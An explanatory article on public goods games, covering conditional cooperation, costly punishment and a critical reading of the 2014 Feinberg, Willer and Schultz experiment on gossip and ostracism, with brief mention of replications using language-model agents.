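# Gossip and ostracism in public goods games, with people and with simulated agents

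## What is a public goods game, and why does cooperation in it decline?

A public goods game is an experiment in which several players each receive an endowment of points and choose, at the same time, how much of it to put into a shared fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund, splits it equally among the players regardless of what each contributed, and pays out the points in money at the end. Economists and psychologists use the game as a simple model of street lighting, strikes, clean air and group coursework, which benefit everyone involved but which each person would rather leave to others. Outside the laboratory, people respond to those who don't contribute partly by gossiping about them and partly by ostracising them, and experimenters have added both responses to the game. Their effects depend on what happens in the game without them, where cooperation usually declines.

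### The dilemma in numbers

Write e for the endowment, n for the number of players and c₁ to cₙ for their contributions. Player i then earns, in one round,

earnings of i = e − cᵢ + m × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The marginal return, m, is what a player gets back from each point he or she contributes. It equals the multiplier on the fund divided by the number of players.

A player who contributes a point gives up 1 and gets back m, so if m is below 1, the player loses by contributing, whatever the others do. But every other member also receives m, so a group of n gains n × m − 1 in total, which is positive when m is above 1/n. When m is between 1/n and 1, keeping a point therefore benefits the player but hurts the group. Outside that range there is no dilemma. If m is above 1, even a selfish player would contribute everything, and if m is below 1/n, contributing reduces the group's total, so nobody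 should contribute.

Suppose four players have 20 points each and the multiplier is 1.6, so that m is 0.4. Several of the experiments below used these numbers. If all four contribute everything, the fund of 80 becomes 128 and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the three earn 24 each and the fourth earns 44. If only one contributes everything and the others contribute nothing, that player earns 8 and the others earn 28 each. Whatever the others contribute, a player earns 12 points more by contributing nothing than by contributing everything. Contributing little or nothing while sharing in what others contribute is called free-riding.

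In theory, repeating the game does not lead selfish players to contribute if everyone knows which round is the last. They contribute nothing in the last round. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they contribute nothing then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### What people do

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a survey of twelve experiments in which average contributions began at 40 to 60 percent of the endowment. By the final round, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing, and many of the others gave close to nothing.

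Contributions can fall quickly. Johnson (2024), in *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers*, reanalysed an experiment in which 256 people played 27 rounds in groups that changed every round. The average contribution fell from 6.5 tokens to 1.6 by round nine and 1.1 by the end. The median contribution was already zero in round three. Still, about a fifth of the participants contributed something even in the last round.

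The usual explanation for the decline is conditional cooperation, which means that many people contribute only if others do too, or if they expect them to. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured this directly in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* They asked 44 students in Zurich to fill in a table stating how much they would contribute if the other three members of their group gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. The table determined the actual contribution of one member of each group, chosen afterwards by rolling a die, so a careless answer could cost money. The game was played only once, so the students had no reason to build up goodwill. Half of them contributed more as the others' average rose. About 30 percent wrote zero in every row. Another 14 percent increased their contributions up to about the midpoint and then reduced them.

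Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly, though. Most gave somewhat less. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) showed in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, a study of 140 students, that this small bias matters more than the presence of outright free-riders. They collected the same kind of table from each student, had the same students play ten ordinary rounds, and asked before each round what they expected the others to give. The students updated their expectations sensibly, blending what they had expected before with what they had just seen. In simulations, contributions fell when players followed the students' real tables, but stayed at the starting level of about 8 tokens when players matched the others exactly.

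On average, people's tables had them giving roughly 1 token plus 0.43 of the others' average contribution. If everybody follows that rule and expects the last round to repeat itself, a group that starts at 8 tokens each drops to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and settles a little below 2. Contributions fall this way even though no one in the group is a free-rider. Real groups fall more slowly, because expectations lag and because people in the live game gave somewhat more than their tables implied.

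### Disappointment or confusion?

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) dispute this account in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*. They argue that many players misunderstand the game at first, contribute because they think it pays, and stop when they learn that it doesn't. Ordinary experiments can't separate this learning from disappointment with other people, because players see both their own earnings and their partners' contributions. So they varied what 616 participants in Lausanne saw after each round. In some groups players saw only their own earnings, in some only what the group had contributed, in some both and in some neither. Contributions fell an estimated 1.7 percentage points per round faster among players who saw only earnings than among those who saw only contributions. A player who understood the rules could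 have worked out the earnings from the contributions, so seeing the earnings on the screen should have made no difference to that player.

That is a problem for the simple explanation, and it also casts some doubt on the tables. Burton-Chellew and Guérin point out that people adjust their contributions to those of computer players too, where fairness can hardly be the reason. Some of the "conditional cooperators" may be copying others in a game they haven't understood.

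Learning alone doesn't easily explain the decline. Fischbacher and Gächter cite an older experiment by the economist James Andreoni in which contributions recovered when the game restarted, but someone who has learned that contributing loses money should not need to learn it again. In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) report that a significant fraction of their reciprocating players became unconditional defectors during the experiment, and few changed in the other direction. Players' contribution tables may therefore change with experience. All of these processes probably occur together, in proportions nobody has established.

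On any of these accounts, a player in the plain game who resents a free-rider can retaliate only by contributing less, which is a poor method because it harms all the other members and not only the free-rider. With the numbers above, cutting a contribution by 10 points takes 4 points from each of the others, including those who gave everything, and gains the player 6 points. The cut looks like more free-riding to the rest of the group, who often can't tell who made it because many experiments show them only the group total. If they are conditional cooperators, they contribute less too.

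### Paying to punish

The obvious remedy is a response aimed at one person. In what economists call costly punishment, a player spends some of their own earnings to reduce another player's. The standard demonstration is Fehr and Gächter's experiment, in which 112 students in Zurich played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in groups of four with 20 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.4.

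In the punishment rounds, players saw each member's contribution and could then assign punishment points to any of the other three. Each point destroyed 10 percent of what the target had earned from the round so far. The cost to the punisher rose steeply, from 1 token for one point to 4 for three, 9 for five and 30 for ten. In the example above, assigning three points to the free-rider with 44 tokens would destroy about 13 of them and cost the punisher 4.

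A selfish player would never pay to punish anyone. Nobody received what the target lost, and some of the students, the "strangers", were put in new groups every round, so any improvement in the target's behaviour would mostly benefit other people. The "partners" stayed together for all ten rounds, but the software shuffled the order of the contributions on the screen so that nobody could follow one person from round to round.

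The students punished all the same, and contributions rose.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the final round with punishment, 82.5 percent of the partners contributed everything they had, while 53 percent of the same people contributed nothing in the final round without it. People mainly punished those who gave less than the others, and they punished larger shortfalls more heavily. Of the partners who were punished for holding something back, 89 percent contributed more in the next round.

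Anger rather than calculation seems to have driven the punishment. An earlier, longer version of the paper with the same title, Fehr and Gächter (1999), includes sessions in which no two people met twice, and players in those sessions punished much as the strangers did. When a separate set of students imagined running into a free-rider from a generous group, they rated their own anger at a median of 6 out of 7.

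But punishment is expensive. In the first round, groups earned about 40 percent less with it than without it, because nobody received the fines and fees. Partners earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and about 20 percent more by the tenth. Strangers earned more only in the last two rounds, by about 10 percent at the end, so in a shorter game punishment would have raised their contributions but lowered their earnings.

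Fehr and Gächter published another version in 2002 with a simpler punishment rule, under which a player could give up one unit to take three from someone else. Macmillan's textbook figure *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation* shows that cooperation rose from trial to trial when players could punish and fell when they couldn't.

Punishment has had less consistent effects in later experiments. *Norms of Punishment* (Bortolotti, Casari and Pancotto, 2014) compared students with members of the general population from the same area and found that punishment raised cooperation only among the students. In *Punishment as a Means of Competition* (2015), contributions fell significantly over five rounds without punishment. When punishment was introduced for five more rounds, contributions no longer fell significantly, but they did not recover. Punishment can raise cooperation a great deal,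 but the near-perfect cooperation of the Zurich partners is at the high end of the results.

### Talking and shutting out

Gossip means passing information or a judgement about an absent person to others. In these experiments, it is usually a note to that person's next partners. Unlike a fine, a note takes no points from anyone. It can only change the target's reputation, which is what others believe about a player's past behaviour, whether they saw it or heard about it. Fehr and Gächter deliberately prevented reputations from forming, so their results show the effect of fines when players know nothing about each other's past behaviour.

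Whether a reputation matters depends on what people can do with it. They might give more to people with a good reputation. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity, which means helping those who have helped others. They might also refuse to play with people who have a bad reputation. Ostracism means that other group members exclude a player for one or more rounds, and expulsion is ostracism that lasts for the rest of the game. Both are forms of partner selection, which covers any choice of whom to interact with. Fehr and Gächter quote an example from the British miners' strike of 1984, when mining communities threw strikebreakers out of their football teams, bands and choirs.

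Many of these experiments use stranger matching, regrouping players each round so that the same people do not meet again. Some researchers only reshuffle at random, so people may meet again without knowing it. Stranger matching matters for gossip in particular because players have no first-hand knowledge of a new partner, and a note from that partner's last group may be their only information. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Michael Schultz added notes and exclusion to one such game in 2014, and researchers have since tried to repeat their experiment with artificial players.

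Those players are language-model agents, programs that choose their moves by prompting a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, with instructions and a record of events. For example, in the public goods experiments in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), each prompt contained the rules, the agent's own last five rounds, anonymised data on the other players, and a request for a decision with a reason.

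## What did the 2014 experiment on gossip and ostracism find?

In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) had the same 216 people play a plain public goods game, a version with gossip, and a version with gossip in which players could also vote somebody out of the group for a round. People contributed least in the plain version, more with gossip, and most when they could gossip and exclude. Contributions rose over time only in the version with exclusion and fell in the other two.

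### The three games

The experimenters ran nine sessions in a behavioural economics laboratory at a large public university. In each session 24 people, with an average age of 20, sat at separate computers and were told not to talk. Each person received $5 plus about $2 to $12 in earnings from the games. Before starting, everyone had to answer five questions about the rules and play a practice round. The questions protect only a little against the confusion that Burton-Chellew and Guérin suspect in experiments like this, because anyone who answered wrongly could keep trying until they got it right.

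Players were in groups of four, and each had 10 points per round, worth 2.5 cents a point. The experimenters doubled the points contributed to the group fund and split them equally among the four members, so the marginal return was 0.5. After each round, players saw what every member of their group had contributed and earned. The computer then moved everyone to a new group so that no two people met more than once in the same game. Over six rounds, a player met 18 of the other 23 people in the room. Players knew each other only by code letters, which changed between games so that nobody carried a reputation from one game into the next.

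Everyone played six rounds of each game, and the order of the games varied between sessions. The gossip game added notes to the basic game. After every round, each player could write a note about one of the three people they had just played with, and the computer delivered it to that person's next partners. The gossip-with-ostracism game also added a vote. From round two on, players who had read the notes could vote anonymously to exclude one member of their new group before anybody contributed. A player with two or more votes against them sat out the round and earned nothing, not even the 10-point endowment.

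The remaining three players then had their fund multiplied by 1.5 instead of 2. Cross, Haber and Yamins, who later rebuilt the experiment with language-model agents in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), explain that the lower multiplier kept potential earnings proportional. A multiplier of 1.5 among three players gives the same marginal return, 0.5, as a multiplier of 2 among four.

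This choice meant that voting someone out couldn't raise the other players' earnings in that round. Suppose three players contribute all 10 points and a fourth contributes nothing. If the fourth stays, the fund of 30 becomes 60 and each player gets 15 back. If the others vote the fourth out, the fund of 30 becomes 45 and each of the three still gets 15 back. Excluding someone who would have contributed 6 points lowered each of the others' earnings by 3. Feinberg and colleagues write that removing free-riders let cooperative people contribute without fear of exploitation. That may well describe how the players felt, even though the vote earned them no money in that round. They may have wanted to punish the free-rider, or disliked contributing next to someone who would end up with 25 points.

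### Contributions

| | Basic | Gossip | Gossip with ostracism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over six rounds, out of 60 | 17.54 | 29.79 | 42.89 |
| Round 1, out of 10 | 4.91 | 6.01 | 6.80 |
| Average of rounds 2 to 6, out of 10 | 2.53 | 4.76 | 7.22 |
| Trend | Falling | Falling more slowly | Rising |

Gossip added about 12 points to the six-round total, and the ostracism vote added another 13. The gap widened as the games went on. By the end, contributions in the gossip-with-ostracism game were more than four times those in the basic game, according to *Ironic effects of prosocial gossip in driving inaccurate social perceptions* (Grayson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2025).

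The contribution figures for the ostracism game are, if anything, too low, because Feinberg and colleagues counted an excluded player's contribution as zero. They report that players were excluded in 15 percent of rounds, but this is a share of individual players' turns, so it makes exclusion sound rarer than it was. It also fits their other figures only if it leaves out round one, when nobody could vote. The sample sizes in their statistical tests imply that 31 people sat out round three, 36 round four, 34 round five and 22 round six. There were 54 groups in each round, so two-thirds of the groups voted somebody out in round four, and about 40 percent still did in the last round. The people who played contributed about 8.5 points on average from round two on, a figure that is high partly because low contributors were sitting out.

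In the first round, players in the ostracism game contributed 1.9 points more than in the basic game and 0.8 more than in the gossip game. Nobody had yet read a note or lost a vote in that game, so the prospect of gossip and exclusion was enough to change behaviour. Fear of exclusion may not be the only reason. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when they expect others to, and some may have contributed because they expected the vote to frighten others into contributing. From round two on, the gap between the ostracism and basic games was larger, averaging 4.7 points per round.

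Contributions in the basic game fell, as they usually do. Gossip slowed the fall but didn't stop it. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that a note about a free-rider also frightens the people who read it. Readers learn that they are about to share a fund with someone who won't contribute, and in the gossip game their only protection is to contribute less themselves. This explanation is plausible and fits the problem that withholding contributions causes in the basic game, but the experiment didn't measure what players feared.

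The researchers suggest that contributions rose in the ostracism game because members were competing to avoid being voted out. The member with the worst reputation is the most likely to be excluded, so a contribution that was safe in round two may look stingy by round five if everyone else has started giving more. Average contributions rose modestly, from 6.80 points in round one to 7.22 over the later rounds, although the later average includes zeros for people who were sitting out.

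### What the notes said and what they did

People gossiped often, writing notes on 85 percent of their opportunities in the gossip game (5.1 out of six) and 82 percent in the ostracism game. Sending a note was free, but it brought the writer no direct gain, since the writer would not meet its subject again in that game.

Players wrote mostly about people who had contributed less than the rest of their group. Grayson and colleagues, who include two of the three original researchers, reanalyzed the notes from the first round of the gossip game. Of the 216 players, 183 had written one. Coders had classed 117 of these notes as negative, 42 as positive and 24 as neutral. Of the notes, 122 were about the lowest contributor among the writer's three partners, 51 about the highest and only 4 about the one in the middle.

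The negative notes focused disproportionately on free-riders. Only 21 players had contributed nothing in that round, while 56 had contributed everything. Yet in 18 of the 19 groups with at least one complete free-rider, every note was about a free-rider. Every note was about a full contributor in only six of the 35 groups that had at least one.

In one group, for example, the members contributed 7, 8, 5 and 0. The three who contributed all wrote notes about the free-rider. One only reported the zero, another added that it was "the least of the group", and the third added "LAAAAAAAAAAAME". The free-rider praised the person who had given 8 as a "good player".

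All four of these notes gave the exact contribution, which the writers had just seen on their screens, and nobody had much reason to lie. Gossip in this experiment could therefore be close to an accurate record of what someone had done, with an opinion attached, which limits how far the results apply to ordinary life. In the university's press release (Parker, 2014, *Stanford research*), Willer compares the findings to a workplace. He argues that it would be hard to stop people from cutting corners if employees couldn't pass on what they had seen and managers couldn't fire anyone. He may be right, but colleagues rarely know exactly how much work somebody has done, and some of them gain from making a rival look bad.

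To see whether voters used the notes, Feinberg and colleagues had three coders who didn't know the hypotheses rate every note. All three agreed on 86 percent of the notes and settled the rest by discussion. A positive note counted as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1, so a player could arrive in a new group with a reputation score from −3 to +3. Each extra reputation point cut the odds of exclusion in the next round by at least 70 percent. Each extra point of contribution, relative to the group's average, cut them by at least 32 percent.

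A further analysis found that the notes accounted for the link between low contributions and exclusion. People who gave little got bad notes, which led others to vote them out. The design made this nearly inevitable, because voters had only the notes to go on. But voters did take the notes seriously, and they mostly voted against people who had given little. No group excluded anyone who had been the top contributor in their previous group. In some other experiments people fine generous players, which researchers call antisocial punishment, but Feinberg and colleagues saw no sign of that.

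In five of the six rounds of the ostracism game, people who contributed more than the rest of their group were more likely to write a note. Feinberg and colleagues take this to mean that the more generous players did much to keep cooperation going. But in the first-round notes that Grayson and colleagues examined, a writer's own contribution didn't predict whether the note was negative.

### Did exclusion reform the people it hit?

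Ostracised players contributed more when they returned to the game. Players who contributed less than half of their points in the first round of the ostracism game went from an average of 2.67 points in that round to 7.84 by round six. Players who sat out a round contributed 2.86 points more in the round after it than in the round before it, while everyone else's contributions rose by 0.26 points over the same period. Feinberg and colleagues conclude that exclusion compelled these players to conform, and Parker writes that groups use gossip and ostracism to "reform bullies". But the experiment involved no bullying, and its evidence that exclusion reformed low contributors is weaker than these figures suggest.

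The problem is regression to the mean. People's contributions vary from round to round, and groups tend to exclude a player just after an unusually low contribution. The player's next contribution will probably be closer to their normal level whether or not the group excludes them. Suppose a player contributes 4 points when the average is 8, and about half of such a shortfall usually carries over to later rounds. That player would contribute about 6 points next time, even if being excluded had no effect on them.

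Comparing the excluded players with everyone else doesn't solve this. Most of the others were already contributing a lot, and someone who gives 9 points can raise that by only 1. A better comparison would be with players who had contributed just as little but stayed in the game, perhaps because nobody wrote about them or only one person voted against them. Feinberg and colleagues don't report such a comparison or discuss regression to the mean in the article.

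Regression to the mean can't explain the whole pattern, though. It pulls high contributors down as well as low contributors up, so it doesn't change the average, and the average rose even with every excluded player counted as contributing zero. Something about the ostracism game made people contribute more. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from being excluded and how much from the threat of exclusion, which everybody faced.

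Feinberg and colleagues also say that returning players often contributed about as much as those who had not just been excluded. The difference was statistically significant in round three, far from significant in round four, and just short of significant in rounds five and six. Only a few dozen people returned each round, so these tests could easily miss a real difference, and the results from rounds five and six are poor evidence that the groups contributed equally. Feinberg and colleagues themselves cite other studies in which exclusion made people less cooperative.

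### Earnings

Higher contributions don't guarantee higher earnings once groups can exclude people. Four players who contribute everything earn 80 points between them. If they exclude one member and the other three still contribute everything, the total drops to 45. If the excluded member had been contributing nothing, the total drops from 70 to 45, and that member bears the whole loss.

As a result, earnings in the ostracism game were reduced in the early rounds, but they rose steadily from round two on. By round five, average individual earnings were higher than in either of the other games, and by round six total group earnings were too. Earnings were still rising when the game ended.

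Over all six rounds, however, players probably earned slightly less with ostracism than with gossip alone. In the basic and gossip games, players earned an average of 10 points per round plus the average contribution, which comes to 77.5 points over the whole basic game and 89.8 over the gossip game. For the ostracism game, the published figures on contributions and exclusions imply about 86 points. Fehr and Gächter's fines were also slow to pay off. If Feinberg and colleagues had run their games for a few more rounds, players would presumably have earned more with ostracism than with gossip alone, since groups were excluding fewer people by the end. But in a game of this length, most of the financial benefit came from gossip, which was free.

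### The game nobody played

The experiment had one game with neither gossip nor ostracism, one with gossip alone and one with both. Because no game had ostracism alone, the totals show what gossip adds to the plain game and what ostracism adds to gossip, but not what gossip adds to ostracism. Ostracism alone might have produced most of the 25-point gain or none of it.

The gap exists because players met new partners every round. Without notes, they would have been voting on people they knew only by a code letter. An ostracism-only game would need to inform players some other way, such as by keeping the same people together so that they can see for themselves who contributes. Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero did that in *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* and found that exclusion raised contributions without any gossip. So gossip isn't always necessary, but their result can't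 be subtracted from the 2014 totals, because players who stay together have other reasons to cooperate.

Another option is to keep the changing groups and have the computer show everyone's last contribution before the vote. If contributions rose as much as they did with notes, the information alone would explain the increase. If they rose less, something else in the notes would explain the difference, such as the open disapproval or the knowledge that another person had bothered to write. Feinberg and colleagues fairly credit gossip and ostracism together in their title, but their data don't show whether voters needed the gossip itself or only the facts it contained.

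### Nine sessions or 216 people?

A free-rider in round one can discourage three partners, who then contribute less in three different groups in round two and discourage others there. Each player met most of the others during a game, so the 24 people in a session influenced one another. In their main tests, Feinberg and colleagues nevertheless treated the 216 players as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

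The size of the problem depends on how similar players in the same session are. If r is the correlation between two players in a session of 24, the variance of an average is 1 + 23r times what it would be if players were independent. In the worst case, r is 1, so everyone in a session reacts to a change of game in exactly the same way, and the experiment effectively has nine observations, one per session. The test statistics then shrink by a factor of about 4.9, the square root of 24.

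Applying that worst case to the published statistics still leaves a clearly significant difference between the six-round totals of the ostracism game and the basic game. If the two games had the same effect, a difference that large would arise by chance with a probability of about 0.003. The probability is about 0.02 for the gossip game against the basic game and about 0.06 for the ostracism game against the gossip game, which just misses the usual cut-off of 0.05. Real players are never that similar, so the order of the three totals is very likely genuine.

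The smaller findings are less secure. The upward trend in the ostracism game would no longer be significant if r were about 0.08, and the ostracism game's first-round lead over the gossip game would no longer be significant if r were about 0.03. Correlations of that size are quite possible among people who have been playing together. They are somewhat less of a concern for the first-round lead, because players in sessions that began with one of these games had not yet influenced each other. But in most sessions, players must have played another game before each of these.

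In their supplement, Feinberg and colleagues report that the order of the games didn't produce any of the findings, and that the results remained significant in tests that don't assume normally distributed contributions. Neither check deals with the shared sessions. The check on order has the same weakness, because three games can come in six orders, and with nine sessions most orders can have occurred only once or twice.

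Every participant played all three games, so each person served as their own control. This made the comparison more precise, but it also let participants notice what changed between games. Someone who played the basic game and then learned about notes and votes may have guessed that the experimenters expected more cooperation, and cooperated to please them. Playing for real money should limit this effect, but a point was worth only 2.5 cents.

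### Has anyone repeated it?

Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the full experiment with human players. Grayson and colleagues reused the notes in a later study, but they tested what outsiders would conclude from reading them.

*Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016) is the closest test of the gossip part of the 2014 experiment. It used the same 10-point endowment, groups of four, doubled fund and new partners every round, and players could also send notes to a person's next partners. But its players were 265 Americans recruited online, who earned a cent per point, played only four rounds, and could each write about all three partners. Each player was assigned to only one condition, so none could compare versions of the game. Half of the players who could gossip, and half of those who couldn't, could also fine each other.

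Wu and colleagues' analysis accounted for differences between their 20 sessions, which the 2014 tests did not do. Players contributed an average of 7.44 points per round with gossip and 6.38 without it, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.051). The gain of about 1 point is half the 2 points per round that gossip added in 2014.

Wu and colleagues' result supports the direction of the 2014 effect and suggests that its size depends on the circumstances. Their players contributed more than 6 points without gossip, compared with about 3 in the 2014 basic game, so gossip had less room to raise contributions. Their data were also noisier, because the experimenters had to stand in for participants who failed to log in or dropped out.

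Their players could not exclude anyone. The 2014 study's distinctive finding, that contributions rise further when people can act on gossip by voting to exclude someone, therefore still rests on the original nine sessions. Cross and colleagues tried to reproduce all three games, but only with artificial players.

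## Why would the threat of exclusion make a selfish player contribute?

A player who cares only about money has a reason to contribute if free-riding puts enough of their future earnings at risk. In the 2014 experiment, a player who kept all 10 points instead of contributing them gained 5 points immediately. A player who lost the next vote missed out on a round's earnings, typically about 16 points. Whether free-riding was profitable therefore depended on how much it raised the chance of losing the vote.

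### The price of a lost vote

Each point contributed returned half a point to the contributor, whether or not the group had excluded someone. Let E be what a player would earn in the next round, and let p be the increase in the chance of exclusion that comes from contributing nothing instead of everything. Free-riding gains 5 points now and loses p × E on average in the next round, so contributing pays if

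p > 5/E

If everyone in the next group contributes half of their points, E is 15, and a selfish player earns more by contributing if free-riding raises the chance of exclusion by more than one third. If everyone contributes everything, E is 20 and the threshold is one quarter. Even if nobody contributes, an excluded player loses the 10-point endowment, and the threshold is one half. The threat is strongest in groups that already cooperate, because players there have more to lose.

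The formula extends only one round ahead because notes about a player went only to their next partners. A player who sat out a round had no partners to write about them, so they returned with a clean record. Free-riding at every opportunity doesn't change the answer. Among full contributors, a habitual free-rider earns 25 points in each round played and nothing in those missed. If the others exclude this player after a share q of the rounds played, the player averages 25/(1 + q) points per round, which is less than a contributor's 20 when q is above one quarter.

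The published figures imply that people who played from round two on earned about 16 points per round, which puts the threshold at which free-riding stops being profitable at about 31 percent. Feinberg and colleagues found that each extra point of reputation cut the odds of exclusion by at least 70 percent. If a player with no notes had a 5 percent chance of exclusion, one negative note would raise it to about 15 percent, two to 37 percent and three to 66 percent. On these numbers, free-riding still earns more than contributing after one negative note, roughly the same after two, and much less after three. A lone free-rider could expect two or three, since players wrote often and mostly about low contributors.

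A selfish player wouldn't necessarily contribute everything, though. Contributing an extra point leaves the player half a point worse off, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of exclusion by about 3 percentage points. In the 2014 data, an extra point relative to the group's average cut the odds of exclusion by at least 32 percent. Taking that figure at face value, a player with a 25 percent risk should contribute one more point, because doing so would reduce the risk to about 20 percent. A player whose risk was already 5 percent would do better to keep the point, because contributing it would lower the risk by only about 1 percentage point.

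### Why the threat needs gossip

When partners change every round, voters without notes are as likely to exclude a full contributor as a free-rider. Free-riding therefore doesn't raise a player's risk of exclusion (p is zero), and a selfish player has no reason to contribute, however large the loss from exclusion (E) is. Notes help voters tell contributors from free-riders, which makes p positive.

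Without a vote, the next partners can learn from gossip who the free-rider is, but they can respond only by contributing less. Each point they withhold lowers the free-rider's payoff by half a point, so the three partners must withhold 10 points in total to cancel the 5 gained by free-riding. In the later rounds of the gossip game, three players contributed about 14 points in total on average, so they would have had to cut their contributions by about 70 percent whenever they met a known free-rider. They would also have hurt each other. If each withheld a third of the 10 points, each would have ended up about 1.7 points worse off, even after counting the points saved.

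Gossip alone raised contributions by about 2 points per round in the 2014 study, which is hard to explain by selfish calculation. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that people also behave more generously when something reminds them of their reputation.

Someone has to write the notes, but a selfish player who will never meet the free-rider again gains nothing by writing one. Writing notes was free in the 2014 study. Kamei and Putterman (2015) charged players for reporting on their partners in an experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Most cooperators still paid to report a partner who had defected when the report could reduce the defector's future earnings and help the next partner.

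Reporting offenders may be less attractive in a community where people keep dealing with one another. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, point out that a victim may prefer to start shirking herself instead of telling her neighbours the truth. If ostracism is permanent, this temptation is so strong that the community achieves no more cooperation than two partners could enforce between themselves. Ostracism can achieve more if the community eventually forgives offenders. In the 2014 experiment, exclusion lasted only one round, and players lost nothing by writing an honest note.

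### Fear, removal, reassurance and rivalry

The threat of exclusion can deter free-riding because players fear being voted out. Exclusion can also raise contributions by removing free-riders, reassuring people who want to cooperate, and making players compete to look generous.

Excluding a low contributor raises the average contribution even if nobody changes their behaviour. If three people contribute 10 points and a fourth contributes nothing, the average is 7.5, and it rises to 10 when the fourth sits out. This effect can't explain the higher totals in 2014, because those totals count every excluded player as contributing zero. It accounts for at most 1.3 points of the 8.5-point average among those who played from round two on.

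Reassurance works on conditional cooperators, whom Kurzban (2001) describes as unwilling to contribute much more than others do. A vote can reassure them by keeping free-riders out or by frightening free-riders into contributing. But reassurance probably can't fully explain why people in the 2014 ostracism game contributed about 85 percent. The average contribution table that Fischbacher and Gächter collected in 2009 implies that people would give only about 9.6 of their 20 tokens, just under half, even if everyone else gave all 20.

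An experimenter could separate reassurance from deterrence by privately telling one member of each group that nobody can vote them out, while the others remain at risk. That player would stop contributing if they had done so only out of fear of exclusion, but would continue if they had needed reassurance that the others would contribute, because the others can still be voted out.

With rivalry, a player's safety from exclusion depends on what the others contribute. Feinberg and colleagues borrow the idea from biology, where models of "biological markets" assume that individuals choose partners by what they offer. The resulting contest to appear generous is called competitive altruism. *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans* (Barclay, 2007) describes public generosity as a possible costly signal that someone intends to cooperate. The giver could recoup what they gave by attracting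 cooperative partners and getting better treatment from them.

Rivalry to avoid exclusion can push contributions up. Suppose voters always exclude the lowest contributor and break ties at random. Four players who each contribute 5 points all face a 25 percent risk. One of them can remove that risk by contributing 6, which costs half a point and saves 4 points on average if E is 16. The others have the same incentive, so the players outbid each other until everyone contributes 10. Real voters don't follow this rule so strictly, and the 2014 vote penalized coming last without rewarding the top contributor. Feinberg and colleagues expect that competition would have been fiercer if players could also have chosen whom to include.

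Guaranteeing that anyone who contributes at least 5 points won't be expelled would test whether players compete to avoid expulsion. Selfish players would still contribute 5 out of fear, but would gain nothing by trying to give more than each other. Voting records can also show whether the same contribution attracts more expulsion votes as the average contribution rises. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, let players in a lasting group expel members for the rest of the game. In a longer working paper on the same experiment, Cinyabuguma and colleagues report that the contribution needed to be safe kept rising. Contributing 8 out of 10 carried a higher risk of expulsion votes in a group that averaged 9.5 than in one that averaged 8.

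### The last round

A selfish player who knows which round is last contributes nothing in it, because no vote to exclude them can follow. If players cannot exclude each other, they then have no selfish reason to contribute in the round before, and so on back to the first. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) proves that selfish players can still cooperate in the earlier rounds if exclusion is possible.

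Any explanation must first show why selfish players would carry out the threat. In the 2014 game, when someone was excluded, each of the others lost half of what that person would have contributed. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen illustrate the problem with a parable about a tribesman who skips the communal hunt. He argues that he has as much reason as anyone to hunt tomorrow and that everyone will have more meat if he stays, but the tribe expels him immediately.

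In their solution, nobody contributes in the last round, so the group loses nothing by excluding a member then, and selfish players are willing to exclude anyone who defected in the round before. This makes the threat of exclusion credible in the next-to-last round, and everyone contributes.

In earlier rounds, excluding a player hurts the group, so the players need a reason to vote for it. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen describe a strategy, called Banishment, that gives them one. A player who follows it contributes in every round but the last, and votes against anyone who has just broken the rules. Players break the rules by defecting, voting against an innocent member, or failing to vote against a guilty one. Exclusion lasts one round, and the excluded player then returns without further punishment. If everyone else follows Banishment and players care enough about the next round, nobody can gain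 by departing from it.

The proof depends on several assumptions that the 2014 game largely satisfied. Voting was free. An excluded player lost at least the 10-point endowment, while free-riding gained a player 5 points. When nobody contributed, each player earned 10 points whether the group had three members or four. Votes were anonymous, so players couldn't punish someone for failing to vote, but this matters less than it seems because two votes were enough to exclude someone. If all three of the others voted against a free-rider, none of them could change the outcome alone, and none lost anything by voting.

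But players neither gain nor lose by voting, so Hirshleifer and Rasmusen acknowledge that their game has another equilibrium, in which everyone always defects and nobody excludes anyone. Adding "a little morality", a slight pleasure in voting against wrongdoers, makes Banishment the only equilibrium. Altruism wouldn't have this effect, because altruists might be unwilling to exclude anybody.

The same threat can enforce a harmful custom. In an example from Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, six people play two rounds. Each earns 100 points per round if they all do the sensible thing, and 25 if they all follow the custom. Someone who breaks the custom alone earns 40, so without exclusion nobody would follow it. If the others will exclude anyone who breaks it in round one, leaving that person with a loss of 150 in round two, everyone can end up following it in round one. Each player then earns 125 over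 the two rounds instead of 200. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen suggest that fear of losing trading partners could sustain discrimination against black workers in this way.

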